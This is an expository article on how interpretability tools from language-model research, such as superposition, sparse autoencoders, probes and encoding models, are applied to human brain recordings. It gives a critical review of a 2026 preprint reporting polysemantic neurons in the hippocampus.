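# Interpretability Methods from Language Models Tested in the Brain

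## How language models and brains are recorded, taken apart and compared

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Training adjusts its billions of internal numbers automatically, so its builders do not know in advance what those numbers will encode. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out, by studying the computations inside a network as well as its outputs. Neuroscientists have a comparable problem with the human brain. Since about 2024, some have tried methods and ideas from interpretability research on single neurons in the hippocampus, a deep brain structure important for memory, and on scans of the areas that handle language.

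Researchers apply interpretability methods from language models to the brain because the two are roughly similar. Both turn words into patterns of activity across many units, and researchers can record these patterns and study what they represent. The two differ most in how much access researchers have to them. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron in a model at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. Nobody can do anything close to this in a living person.

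### Inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common tokenizer, in an example from Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long), and the layers of the network then revise that vector one after another. Researchers call the running vector for each token the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, once through its attention heads and once through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and we leave out a rescaling step, then

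$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the vector at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the attention heads and MLPs have added up to that point. Researchers can therefore study how much a single component contributed. Neuroscientists can also compare the vector for each word of a story, at every layer, with a listener's brain response to that word.

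Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes a query vector $q_t$ from the current token $t$, and a key vector $k_s$ and a value vector $v_s$ from each token $s$ up to and including $t$. The match between query and key sets the weight:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})},$$

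where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights sum to one, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values, after a final linear map, to the current token's residual stream. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector might begin with traces of both the animal and the sport and drop the animal once attention has brought in "baseball" from earlier in the text. Some heads have a very specific job. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever followed it.

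A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean". Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, the space of all the vectors a layer can produce. A token's vector is then approximately a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. The classic evidence is that subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Barez and colleagues consider the idea that features are directions a useful approximation, and they list counterexamples.

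Single neurons would be easier to study than directions, but only some have a clear meaning. Many respond to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

### Superposition: three features in two dimensions

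One explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping (non-orthogonal) directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do this. Each network compressed a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and was trained to recover the original values as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

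The arithmetic fits on paper for three features in two dimensions. Three equally important, equally rare features settle into an equilateral triangle, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad w_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The network reads a feature back out by taking the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each active feature shifts the readings of the other two by that amount. This shift is called interference. With the bias $b$ set to zero, the readings are as follows.

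| Features active | Vector $h$ | Raw readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the interference is all negative, so the ReLU removes it and recovery is perfect. When two are active, both are recovered at half strength, and when all three are active, none is recovered. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features are active together. If the features are independent, two or more coincide on about 0.7 percent of inputs when each is active 5 percent of the time, and on half of all inputs when each is active half the time.

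Elhage and colleagues saw this trade-off in networks they trained to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five in a pentagon. Real models have far more dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of *almost* orthogonal ones grows exponentially with $n$, and these interfere only slightly.

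The triangle also shows how superposition could produce polysemantic neurons. If the two coordinates of $h$ are two neurons, the second goes up for feature 2 and down for feature 3, and the first changes with all three. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two unrelated contexts, the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Barez and colleagues accordingly still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Likewise, a human neuron's response to unrelated words is compatible with superposition but does not establish it.

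### Sparse autoencoders

If features do overlap, researchers must separate them to study them. In general this is impossible, because there are more unknown feature values than measured numbers. It becomes possible when only a few features are active at a time, which is the condition a sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on. An SAE is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the first. It rebuilds each activation vector using only a few features from a large dictionary.

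Take an activation vector $x$. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset $b_d$, multiplies by a matrix with one row per dictionary feature, adds a second offset $b_e$, and sets negative results to zero:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_d) + b_e\big).$$

The entries of $f$ are the strengths of the features, most of them zero. The decoder then adds the features back together, each with its own direction $d_i$, a column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$:

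$$\hat{x} = b_d + W_{dec}f = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over the data:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The reconstruction term penalises inaccuracy, and the sparsity term penalises feature activity in proportion to its size. The constant $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Researchers usually also fix the length of each $d_i$ at one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the activities tiny and the directions long, with no gain in sparsity. Given points from the triangle above, nearly all of which lie along one of three rays, a well-trained SAE should return those three rays.

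Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues independently developed the approach at about the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

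An SAE returns numbered features without names. To label one, researchers collect the passages of text on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. For one feature found by Bricken and colleagues, those passages shared Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active. A label based on the top examples can be less accurate for weaker activations. Arabic accounted for 98 percent of tokens where this feature was strongly active, but only 25 percent where it was barely active. To test what the feature did, Bricken and colleagues removed it from the activations, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. The single neuron that tracked the feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so researchers looking at neurons alone would not have found the feature.

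Researchers now often have another language model do the labelling. Keller and Eisenmann describe an early attempt from 2023, in which GPT-4 wrote descriptions of the neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. The descriptions predicted the activity of more than 1,000 neurons well, with correlations of at least 0.8, but failed for the vast majority. SAE features are generally easier to describe than neurons, though researchers dispute whether the network actually computes with them. There is also no agreed score for how good a dictionary is. Bricken and colleagues looked for one without success, so they used several imperfect measures and read the features by eye.

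### What brain recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygenation, which changes over several seconds after neurons in a region become active. A scanner divides the brain into voxels, small volumes that each yield one signal. Keller and Eisenmann describe a typical voxel as 27 cubic millimetres, with a signal that averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Each scan usually takes a second or two, long enough for a speaker to say several words. But fMRI covers the whole brain and needs no surgery, so healthy volunteers can lie in the scanner and listen to hours of stories.

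Electrocorticography (ECoG) records electrical activity from electrodes on the surface of the brain. Surgeons choose where to place the electrodes based on medical need, usually to find where seizures start in people with epilepsy, and some patients agree to take part in language experiments while the electrodes are in. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of a large population of nearby neurons with millisecond precision. Researchers often use the signal's power at high frequencies, above roughly 70 cycles per second, as a stand-in for how strongly the local neurons are firing.

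Single-neuron recording is the only one of the three methods that measures individual cells. Very fine electrodes in the tissue pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, and software assigns each spike to a neuron by the spike's shape. The result is a spike count for each neuron and each word, from perhaps a few dozen to a few hundred neurons. Only this method can directly test for polysemantic neurons, because a voxel that responds to both "salmon" and "mortgage" may contain some neurons for fish and others for finance.

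### Encoding models

Most comparisons between models and brains use an encoding model, a regression that predicts a brain response from features of the stimulus. Gallant Lab's *Overview of the Voxelwise Encoding Model (VEM) framework* sets out the procedure for fMRI. Volunteers hear or read something while the scanner runs. Researchers turn the same text into numbers for each moment, which could be word categories, a language model's residual stream or the activities of SAE features. They then fit a separate regression for every voxel. Because blood flow lags behind neural activity, they enter several delayed copies of each feature and let the regression choose the mix. For voxel $v$ at time $t$ the prediction is

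$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \sum_j \sum_k \beta_{v,j,k}\; x_j(t-k),$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th feature and $k$ runs over the delays. With thousands of features and a limited number of scans, ordinary regression would fit the noise. Ridge regression adds a charge for large weights, and chooses $\beta_v$ to minimise

$$\sum_t \big(y_v(t) - \hat{y}_v(t)\big)^2 + \alpha \sum_{j,k} \beta_{v,j,k}^2.$$

Cross-validation sets the strength of the regularization penalty. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, an fMRI study of responses to images, split the training data into ten parts. For each candidate strength, it fitted the model on nine parts and tested it on the tenth, rotating through all ten. It kept the best strength for each voxel, refitted the model on all the training data, and then scored it on images it had never seen. Testing on new images matters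 most, because a model with enough features can fit any training data.

Even a perfect model would not score perfectly, because the same person hearing the same sentence twice gives two different recordings. Researchers play some stimuli repeatedly and measure how much of the variance in the response repeats. This gives the noise ceiling, the best score a model could get on those recordings. If 40 percent of a voxel's variance repeats, a model that explains 10 percent of the total variance has explained a quarter of what it could. Some studies report the raw score and others report the share of the ceiling, so this same result could appear as 10 percent or 25 percent.

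According to *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025), if features predict activity in some part of the brain, then some of the information in the features is also encoded there. This is a weaker claim than saying the brain uses those features. For example, word frequency and word length are correlated, so a region that responds to one will appear to respond to the other until the regression includes both. Rotating the feature space, so that every axis becomes a blend of the old ones, also leaves the predictions of ridge regression exactly unchanged, as long as all the weights share one penalty. A high score therefore cannot by itself show which set of axes the brain uses. SAE features are not a rotation of the original activations, so they can change the score, but a better score still needs explaining.

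### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis avoids fitting weights from one system to the other. It compares representational geometry, the pattern of distances between the responses to different stimuli. Researchers present the same $n$ words to a model and to a person, and for each pair of words compute how far apart the two responses are, once in the model and once in the brain:

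$$D^{model}_{ij} = \lVert m_i - m_j\rVert, \qquad D^{brain}_{ij} = \lVert r_i - r_j\rVert,$$

where $m_i$ and $r_i$ are the responses to word $i$. Some use one minus the correlation between the responses as the distance. Each system then has $n(n-1)/2$ distances, or 4,950 for 100 words, and the similarity score is the correlation between the two lists.

Suppose a model places "dog" and "wolf" 0.2 apart, "wolf" and "hammer" 0.8, and "dog" and "hammer" 0.9, while the corresponding distances in a brain region are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The three pairs have the same order in both, so the rank correlation is 1, even though the region separates dogs from wolves much more than the model does. This comparison doesn't require matching individual neurons to units of the model, but it discards information about individual units. A code with one neuron per feature and a code that spreads every feature across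 all the neurons can have identical distances, so we can't tell from a matching geometry whether either system has single-feature neurons, polysemantic ones or superposition.

### How the methods travelled

Keller and Eisenmann trace representational similarity analysis to work on human brain recordings in 2008, which researchers later extended to artificial networks. Several of the other tools also began in neuroscience, including the SAE. Barez and colleagues trace it to proposals from the 1960s onwards that brains represent the world with sparse activity. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field tested the idea on photographs of natural scenes. They looked for a dictionary of small image patches from which they could rebuild any piece of a photograph using only a few patches at a time. Their procedure used no information about cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage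 of vision, yet the patches it found were mostly short, oriented edges, much like the patterns that drive those cells.

The SAE keeps Olshausen and Field's two-part objective, accurate reconstruction with few active elements, but applies it to a network's activations instead of photographs. The older method finds the active elements by solving a new optimisation problem for every image, whereas an SAE's encoder finds them in one pass. Bricken and colleagues wanted this speed because they had billions of vectors to process. They also worried that a sufficiently powerful solver might find features that the language model itself cannot access. An encoder about as simple as one of the model's own layers is less likely to do that.

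A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. Keller and Eisenmann call the technique essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which neuroscientists train a linear classifier on the activity of many voxels to tell what a person is seeing or thinking about. They also describe a probe that used activations from one middle layer of Llama-3-8B to classify simple test statements as true or false, with 94 percent accuracy. Success with either technique shows that a linear readout can extract the information, but not whether the network or brain uses it.

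Researchers have recently brought interpretability methods back to neuroscience in three ways, which call for different kinds of evidence. In one, they use an encoding model to predict brain responses from a language model's features, and all the interpretability work is done on the language model. If the features are labelled, researchers can use a voxel's weights to describe in words what the voxel seems to respond to. Any error in the labels carries over to that description, which is also subject to the limits on what an encoding model can show.

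Other researchers run the tools on neural data, for example by training an SAE directly on spikes or a grammar probe on ECoG. In the doctoral thesis *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Bricken (2025) predicts that SAEs will probably work on brain data, because the conditions that favour superposition in models are likely to hold in brains too. But brain recordings provide far less data. *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Bricken led, used 8 billion activation vectors from every neuron in the layer, while an hour of speech at an ordinary pace contains about 9,000 words, and electrodes record a tiny fraction of the cells involved. An SAE also produces a dictionary of features from any data it is trained on, so finding features in neural data proves little until someone tests them on new recordings or against a control.

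In the remaining form, researchers borrow only an idea from work on language models. Someone finds superposition or induction heads in a language model and asks whether human neurons do something similar, often using conventional statistics. What matters is whether the model finding predicts something neuroscientists would not already have expected. Superposition makes that hard to establish because, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, it is closely related to population coding, the long-standing view in neuroscience that groups of neurons represent things jointly. Showing that single neurons help represent many things would mostly confirm that older view. Evidence for superposition in the stricter sense would have to show a geometry with more features than dimensions, and interference between those features of the kind the triangle shows.

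## Neurons in the human hippocampus that respond to many unrelated words

In May 2026, Yan and Hayden, with Li, Franch, Sheth and other neuroscientists and neurosurgeons, reported finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to many unrelated words, in the human hippocampus. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026), their preprint, concludes that this finding supports the idea that the brain uses superposition. The recordings give reasonable support to the finding itself, with some doubt about how unrelated the words are, but very little support to the conclusion about superposition.

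### From spikes to fitted responses

The volunteers were 15 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. They listened to six stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, totalling 7,346 words and 47 minutes. The electrodes recorded 498 neurons, and the team analysed their responses to nouns.

Most nouns come up too few times in 47 minutes to measure a neuron's response to each one reliably, so the team fitted an encoding model to each neuron. They took the GPT-2 vector for each noun (from layer 36) and kept its values on the first 100 principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. Ridge regression then gave each neuron a weight for each component, so the neuron's fitted response to a noun depends on the weighted sum of that noun's 100 values.

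To test whether the neurons carried information about meaning, the team compared this model on held-out data with one that used only the neuron's average firing. They also report reconstructing words from the neurons' activity, many of them perfectly and nearly all the others closely.

### Population geometry and the thirteen modules

Nouns whose GPT-2 vectors were farther apart tended to evoke patterns of activity that were farther apart across the neurons, and the two distances matched better as the team included more neurons. Yan and Hayden take this as a sign that each neuron carries partial, overlapping information about many words. But adding neurons also averages out noise, so the match would improve for almost any code that involves many neurons. It would improve even if no neuron were polysemantic and some responded only to words for animals, others only to words for food, and so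 on.

As a control, the team simulated concept cells, which each respond to one person, place or thing. The simulated cells' activity barely matched GPT-2, and the match did not steadily improve as more cells were included. The definition makes this result almost inevitable, because if each word activates only its own cell, all pairs of words are equally far apart, and "dog" is as far from "wolf" as from "hammer". The control is evidence against a pure code of one cell per concept, but not against neurons that respond to broad, sensible categories.

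In a study of ten patients listening to stories, Franch and colleagues had already found that neural distances between words increased with semantic distances in contextual models such as BERT, but decreased with those in static models such as Word2Vec. A contextual model gives "bank" different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan", while a static model gives it the same vector everywhere. According to *The neural code for semantics during language comprehension*, a talk on this work, words with several meanings also evoked a wider range of responses. Pairs of words with very similar meanings sometimes had especially different patterns, which may help the brain distinguish them.

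*Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embedding*, by a different group, reports a similar advantage for contextual embeddings in the inferior frontal gyrus, a language area at the front of the brain, so the advantage doesn't depend on one laboratory or one brain region. Hayden's group has since extended the hippocampal work to bilingual speakers, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*.

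A population of neurons can follow meaning even though its single neurons respond to unrelated words. A single neuron is like latitude, which is nearly the same for Madrid and Beijing although they have little else in common. Latitude and longitude together still place every city near its neighbours.

To look for categories more directly, Yan and Hayden used non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits a table of similarities into parts that add up to the whole. This produced thirteen parts, or modules, each a different weighting of the whole neural population with its own top-scoring words. They compared how far apart in meaning each module's top words were with random sets of the same size. The words were significantly closer together than chance in one module, indistinguishable from chance in eight, and significantly farther apart, or over-dispersed, in four. The pattern held within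 individual patients.

The eight modules at chance are ambiguous, because pure noise would also produce random-looking sets of words. The four over-dispersed modules are more informative, because thirteen tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would give fewer than one false positive on average. However, the team defined meaning for this analysis with fastText, a static model. If neural distances are inversely related to static distances, as Franch and colleagues found, words that evoke similar responses will tend to be far apart in a static model. The over-dispersed modules may be that earlier finding in another form. Also, a module is a pattern across all the neurons, so it can't show what any one of them responds to.

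Neurons in the frontal cortex seem to be more selective. Jamali and colleagues, in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (2024), recorded from the left prefrontal cortex and found neurons that responded to specific word meanings. The responses depended on the sentence, not on how the word sounded. Their combined activity predicted the broad category of each word as the patient heard it. *Semantic coding* (2024), a set of notes on the paper, gives a correlation of 0.17 between differences in neural activity and distances between word vectors, across 133 units. This weak correlation leaves plenty of room for other influences on the same neurons.

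### How many words drive each neuron

Yan and Hayden used two main measures of how selective each neuron was. Lifetime sparseness is close to 1 if a neuron fires for a single word and 0 if it fires equally for all of them. Normalised entropy runs the other way. If $r_i$ is the response to word $i$ of $n$, and $p_i$ is that word's share of the neuron's total response, the standard forms are

$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\right)^2 \big/ \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2}{1 - 1/n}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

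The recorded neurons averaged 0.369 for sparseness and 0.910 for entropy. For comparison, the table shows the scores of an idealised neuron that fires equally for some of 1,000 words and stays silent for the rest.

| Words that drive the neuron | Lifetime sparseness | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 600 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

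The average neuron therefore behaved roughly like one that fires for more than half of all words. The simulated concept cells responded to between 0.2 and 1 percent of concepts, which corresponds to the first two rows. But the recorded neurons' sparseness scores had a standard deviation of 0.305, so some neurons were far more selective than the average.

A neuron that fires at random, regardless of the word, would also score as broadly responsive. To rule this out, the team estimated how much information each neuron's firing gave about which word the patient was hearing, and found more than in the simulated concept cells. This check is sensible, but such estimates are too high when each word occurs only a few times, unless researchers correct for this. Broad firing also does not by itself show polysemanticity, because a neuron that fires more for concrete nouns than for abstract ones would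 respond to hundreds of words and still have a single, simple preference.

### Peaks among nouns the patients never heard

The most direct evidence for polysemanticity comes from maps of each neuron's predicted responses to nouns. The team used the fitted weights to predict these responses for 50,000 nouns. At least 85 percent of the nouns never occurred in the stories, because the patients heard only 7,346 words. The team then arranged the nouns using t-SNE, a method that puts many-dimensional data on a flat map while keeping close neighbours together. For each neuron, the nouns with strong predicted responses formed several separate clusters, which Yan and Hayden call modes.

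The distances between nearest-neighbour modes were more uniform than expected by chance, and the modes pointed in many directions from their common centre. The team looked for the hexagonal pattern of grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves, and did not find it. They suggest a looser resemblance to grid cells in three-dimensional spaces, where the hexagonal pattern breaks down.

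How much of this comes from the neurons and how much from the method? A regression of this kind gives each neuron a single direction in GPT-2's space, and even one direction passes through many unrelated categories. Suppose the 100 numbers for each noun are independent, each with a variance of one. Take two nouns that both lie three standard deviations out along the neuron's direction, which puts them among roughly the top 70 of 50,000. They share that one component and nothing else, so their cosine similarity is about

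$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 99} \approx 0.08,$$

compared with zero for two random nouns. A neuron's favourite nouns would thus look almost as unrelated as random ones, whatever direction the regression had found. Since interpretability researchers usually treat a feature as a direction, a neuron that follows one direction may even be representing one feature. It's polysemantic only if the direction mixes several meaningful properties.

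Over-dispersion is harder to explain away, because in this simplified case the top nouns are slightly *closer* together than random ones. Yan and Hayden tested for it in single neurons by comparing the distances among each neuron's top nouns in GPT-2's space with those among random nouns. They found neurons with significantly over-dispersed preferences, and the result held from the top 10 to the top 100 nouns. However, real GPT-2 vectors are less regular than the simplified ones. Nouns with unusual vectors are more likely to get extreme predictions and may also lie far from one another. Comparing the fitted neurons with randomly drawn weights, as well as with random nouns, would show whether this explains the result.

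The t-SNE map adds another uncertainty because it distorts long distances and can split one continuous region into separate clusters. The team reduced this problem by measuring distances between modes in the original space, but they still used the map to draw the boundaries between modes. In a space with many dimensions, random points are also all at similar distances from one another. The test of whether the modes are unusually regular therefore depends on how closely the chance comparison matches them, including in how many nouns each mode averages over.

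Two controls show that the results are not an artefact of ridge regression. Principal components and ridge regression both tend to spread weight over many dimensions, which could make any neuron look broadly tuned. The team repeated the analyses with non-negative factors of the embeddings and elastic net regression, a sparser method that sets many weights to exactly zero. The results did not change. The simulated concept cells also had narrow peaks on the map, so the method doesn't give every neuron several modes. But the sparse method still fits a linear model to the embeddings, and neither control replaces predictions about unheard nouns with measured responses.

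### What the unrelated words could have in common

Words that are far apart in an embedding can still share a property that the neuron responds to. With a language model, researchers could test each suspected property on thousands of new inputs, but their time with patients is too short for that.

A neuron may respond to words with unrelated meanings because of how they sound, for example if it responds to loud or high-pitched syllables. Puffay, Franch and colleagues (2026) examine acoustic and linguistic influences during story listening in *Single neuron encoding of acoustic and linguistic information in the human hippocampus*. Grammar and word position could also explain these responses. NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026) describes neural activity that reflects grammar, and *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, a study of attention-like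 context effects, reports hippocampal neurons that encode word position. Franch and colleagues controlled for some of these factors. According to a Russian-language news report on their study (Gubailovsky, 2026), the neurons still reflected word meaning after the team removed the effects of phonemes and grammar.

A patient's own history could also link the words. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, a 2026 review, describes a hippocampal neuron that responded to pictures of an airplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!* New links can form within hours if a patient sees two things together. GPT-2's vectors contain no information about a patient's private associations, so some apparently polysemantic neurons may reflect them. These associations are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since it would take an enormous number of them to connect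 half of all the nouns in a set of podcasts.

### From polysemantic neurons to superposition

Even if the neurons are thoroughly polysemantic, superposition does not follow, as the example of one neuron and four contexts showed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that superposition implies polysemanticity, because if a layer responds to far more features than it has neurons, its neurons must on average respond to more than one feature each. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition: features that are orthogonal but not aligned with the neurons, nonlinear representations, and compositional representations that have no separate features.

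Two neurons are enough to show the first. Let neuron A fire above its baseline for both feature 1 and feature 2, and let neuron B fire above its baseline for feature 1 and below it for feature 2. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the strengths of the features, then

$$A = f_1 + f_2, \qquad B = f_1 - f_2.$$

Both neurons are polysemantic, but $A + B$ equals $2f_1$ and $A - B$ equals $2f_2$, even when both features are active. The two features occupy two dimensions and do not interfere.

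Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can leave some neurons with several features even when there are more neurons than features. This matters for the hippocampus because it has tens of millions of neurons, far more than the number of words anyone knows, although there could be many more features than words.

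Yan and Hayden argue that language is an ideal case for superposition because it involves a huge number of concepts, very few of which occur together. Rare features do interfere with each other less often, as the triangle of three features in two dimensions showed. This is a reason to expect superposition, but the recordings would still have to show it. In one test, the team split the nouns into high and low groups along each of the 100 GPT-2 components, trained a linear classifier on 70 percent of the nouns, and classified the rest better than chance. They take this as evidence that the neural geometry generalises to new words, and it probably does. But 498 neurons provide enough dimensions to represent 100 components without superposition.

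Finding more features than recorded neurons would not establish superposition either, because almost any rich code looks like superposition when researchers record few enough of its neurons. Even if the whole hippocampus gave every feature its own orthogonal direction, those directions would overlap in a sample of 33 neurons from one patient, because the sample has too few dimensions to keep them apart.

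Language model researchers can go further because they have access to every neuron in a layer. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found three neurons that each responded to many unrelated word combinations. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. The paper also checked the network's parameters for large input weights combined with strongly negative biases, a sign of superposition. Nobody can measure the corresponding quantities in a patient's hippocampus. Even in models, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), researchers have not measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from other causes.

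### Context and mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists had a term for neurons with several preferences well before this study. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) states that neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity". But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* uses "mixed selectivity" only for neurons that respond to combinations of task variables, such as which picture an animal sees and which rule it is following.

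The proposed benefits also differ. Suppose one neuron signals whether A is present and another whether B is, each with a 1 or a 0. Applying a threshold to a weighted sum of the two signals cannot determine whether *exactly one* of them is present. If a third neuron fires only when both are present, the sum $A + B - 2AB$ equals 1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. This mixed neuron adds a dimension to the population's activity, which makes the new distinction easy to read out. Superposition has the opposite purpose, which is to fit more features into the existing dimensions.

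The context results in the preprint are closer to mixed selectivity. Yan and Hayden compared three models of each neuron: one based on the word alone, one that added the effect of the preceding words, and one in which the preceding words could change how the neuron responded to meaning. The third model performed best for nearly every length of context, and about a quarter of all neurons showed a significant effect only in this model. This is nonlinear mixed selectivity in the standard sense, with word and context as the two variables, and describing it this way doesn't require assuming how many features the hippocampus stores.

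The neurons' preferences also seemed to shift from story to story. The team fitted each neuron's tuning on random halves of the data and found larger differences between stories than within one. This was true in all fifteen patients, and the differences did not grow with the time between stories, so slow drift in the recordings is an unlikely cause. But regression weights also depend on the words used in the fit, so a neuron with fixed but nonlinear tuning can have different weights for a story about a hospital and a story about the sea.

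The geometry of the whole population was more stable. For nouns that occurred in two stories, the team computed the distances between the neural responses in each story and correlated the two sets of distances. The average correlation over the 15 pairs of stories was 0.206, compared with −0.001 for mismatched words. Yan and Hayden describe the geometry as preserved, but "partly preserved" would be safer, because both recording noise and a real change in geometry would lower the correlation, and the effect of the noise is unknown.

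The team also tested for pattern separation, the process by which the hippocampus gives similar inputs distinct representations. For nouns that occurred at least five times, neural responses to the same noun differed more when its contexts differed more. However, the team defined context as the average firing of the same neurons during the preceding 1 to 20 words. Firing rates often rise and fall slowly for reasons unrelated to language, which alone would make a noun's response resemble the activity just before it.

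### Concept cells

The main rival view is that parts of the hippocampus and surrounding areas rely on concept cells, each of which represents a single concept however it is presented. Puffay and colleagues give the example of neurons that encode "Luke Skywalker" regardless of which sense the patient uses to perceive the character.

Concept cells also respond during language comprehension. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations* (*Science*, 2024) reports recordings of hippocampal neurons from patients as they read. Cells selective for a particular noun became active again when a pronoun referred to it. "She" can refer to almost anyone, so the cells must have responded to the person rather than the word. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that concept cells appear only when researchers show isolated items.

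Context also seems to affect these cells much less than it affected the neurons in the podcast study. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025) found that neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, kept the same responses in different contexts. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) had patients compare pictures in different contexts. Of 3,109 neurons, 597 responded to the content of the pictures and 200 to the context. These groups were largely separate, with only 50 neurons combining the two. On this account, the brain links an item to its context through coordinated activity in the two populations, with little need for neurons that combine content and context.

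How researchers choose their stimuli may explain much of the disagreement. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, researchers first showed each patient 100 to 150 pictures, six times each. For the main experiment, they kept up to twelve pictures that had clearly driven a neuron. This works well for studying concept cells, but it favours neurons that respond strongly to one thing and provides little information about the rest. Bausch and colleagues also screened their pictures beforehand, yet only 19 percent of their neurons responded to picture content. A small set of pictures also gives researchers few chances to find a second, unrelated preference in a neuron.

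The podcast study has the opposite bias. Its analysis favours neurons that respond a little to many words, and would overlook most concept cells even if the electrodes picked them up. A neuron that responds only to the patient's sister would not respond to a stranger's story. Even if the story mentions a neuron's one preferred concept, it may do so only two or three times, which is too few to fit a regression with 100 weights.

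Yan and Hayden accept that concept cells exist, and suggest that they and polysemantic neurons lie on one continuum. Researchers were already debating whether concept cells respond in an all-or-none way or in a graded way along semantic dimensions. *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, a preprint from October 2025, addresses that question. Researchers could test the continuum directly by recording the same neurons during both picture screening and hours of stories that mention the neurons' preferred concepts. If a neuron that responds to a single picture also responds to half the nouns in a story, then researchers in the two traditions have been describing the same cells. If its response stays specific, the hippocampus probably contains both concept cells and polysemantic neurons as separate kinds.

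## Attention and induction heads as hypotheses about human memory and comprehension

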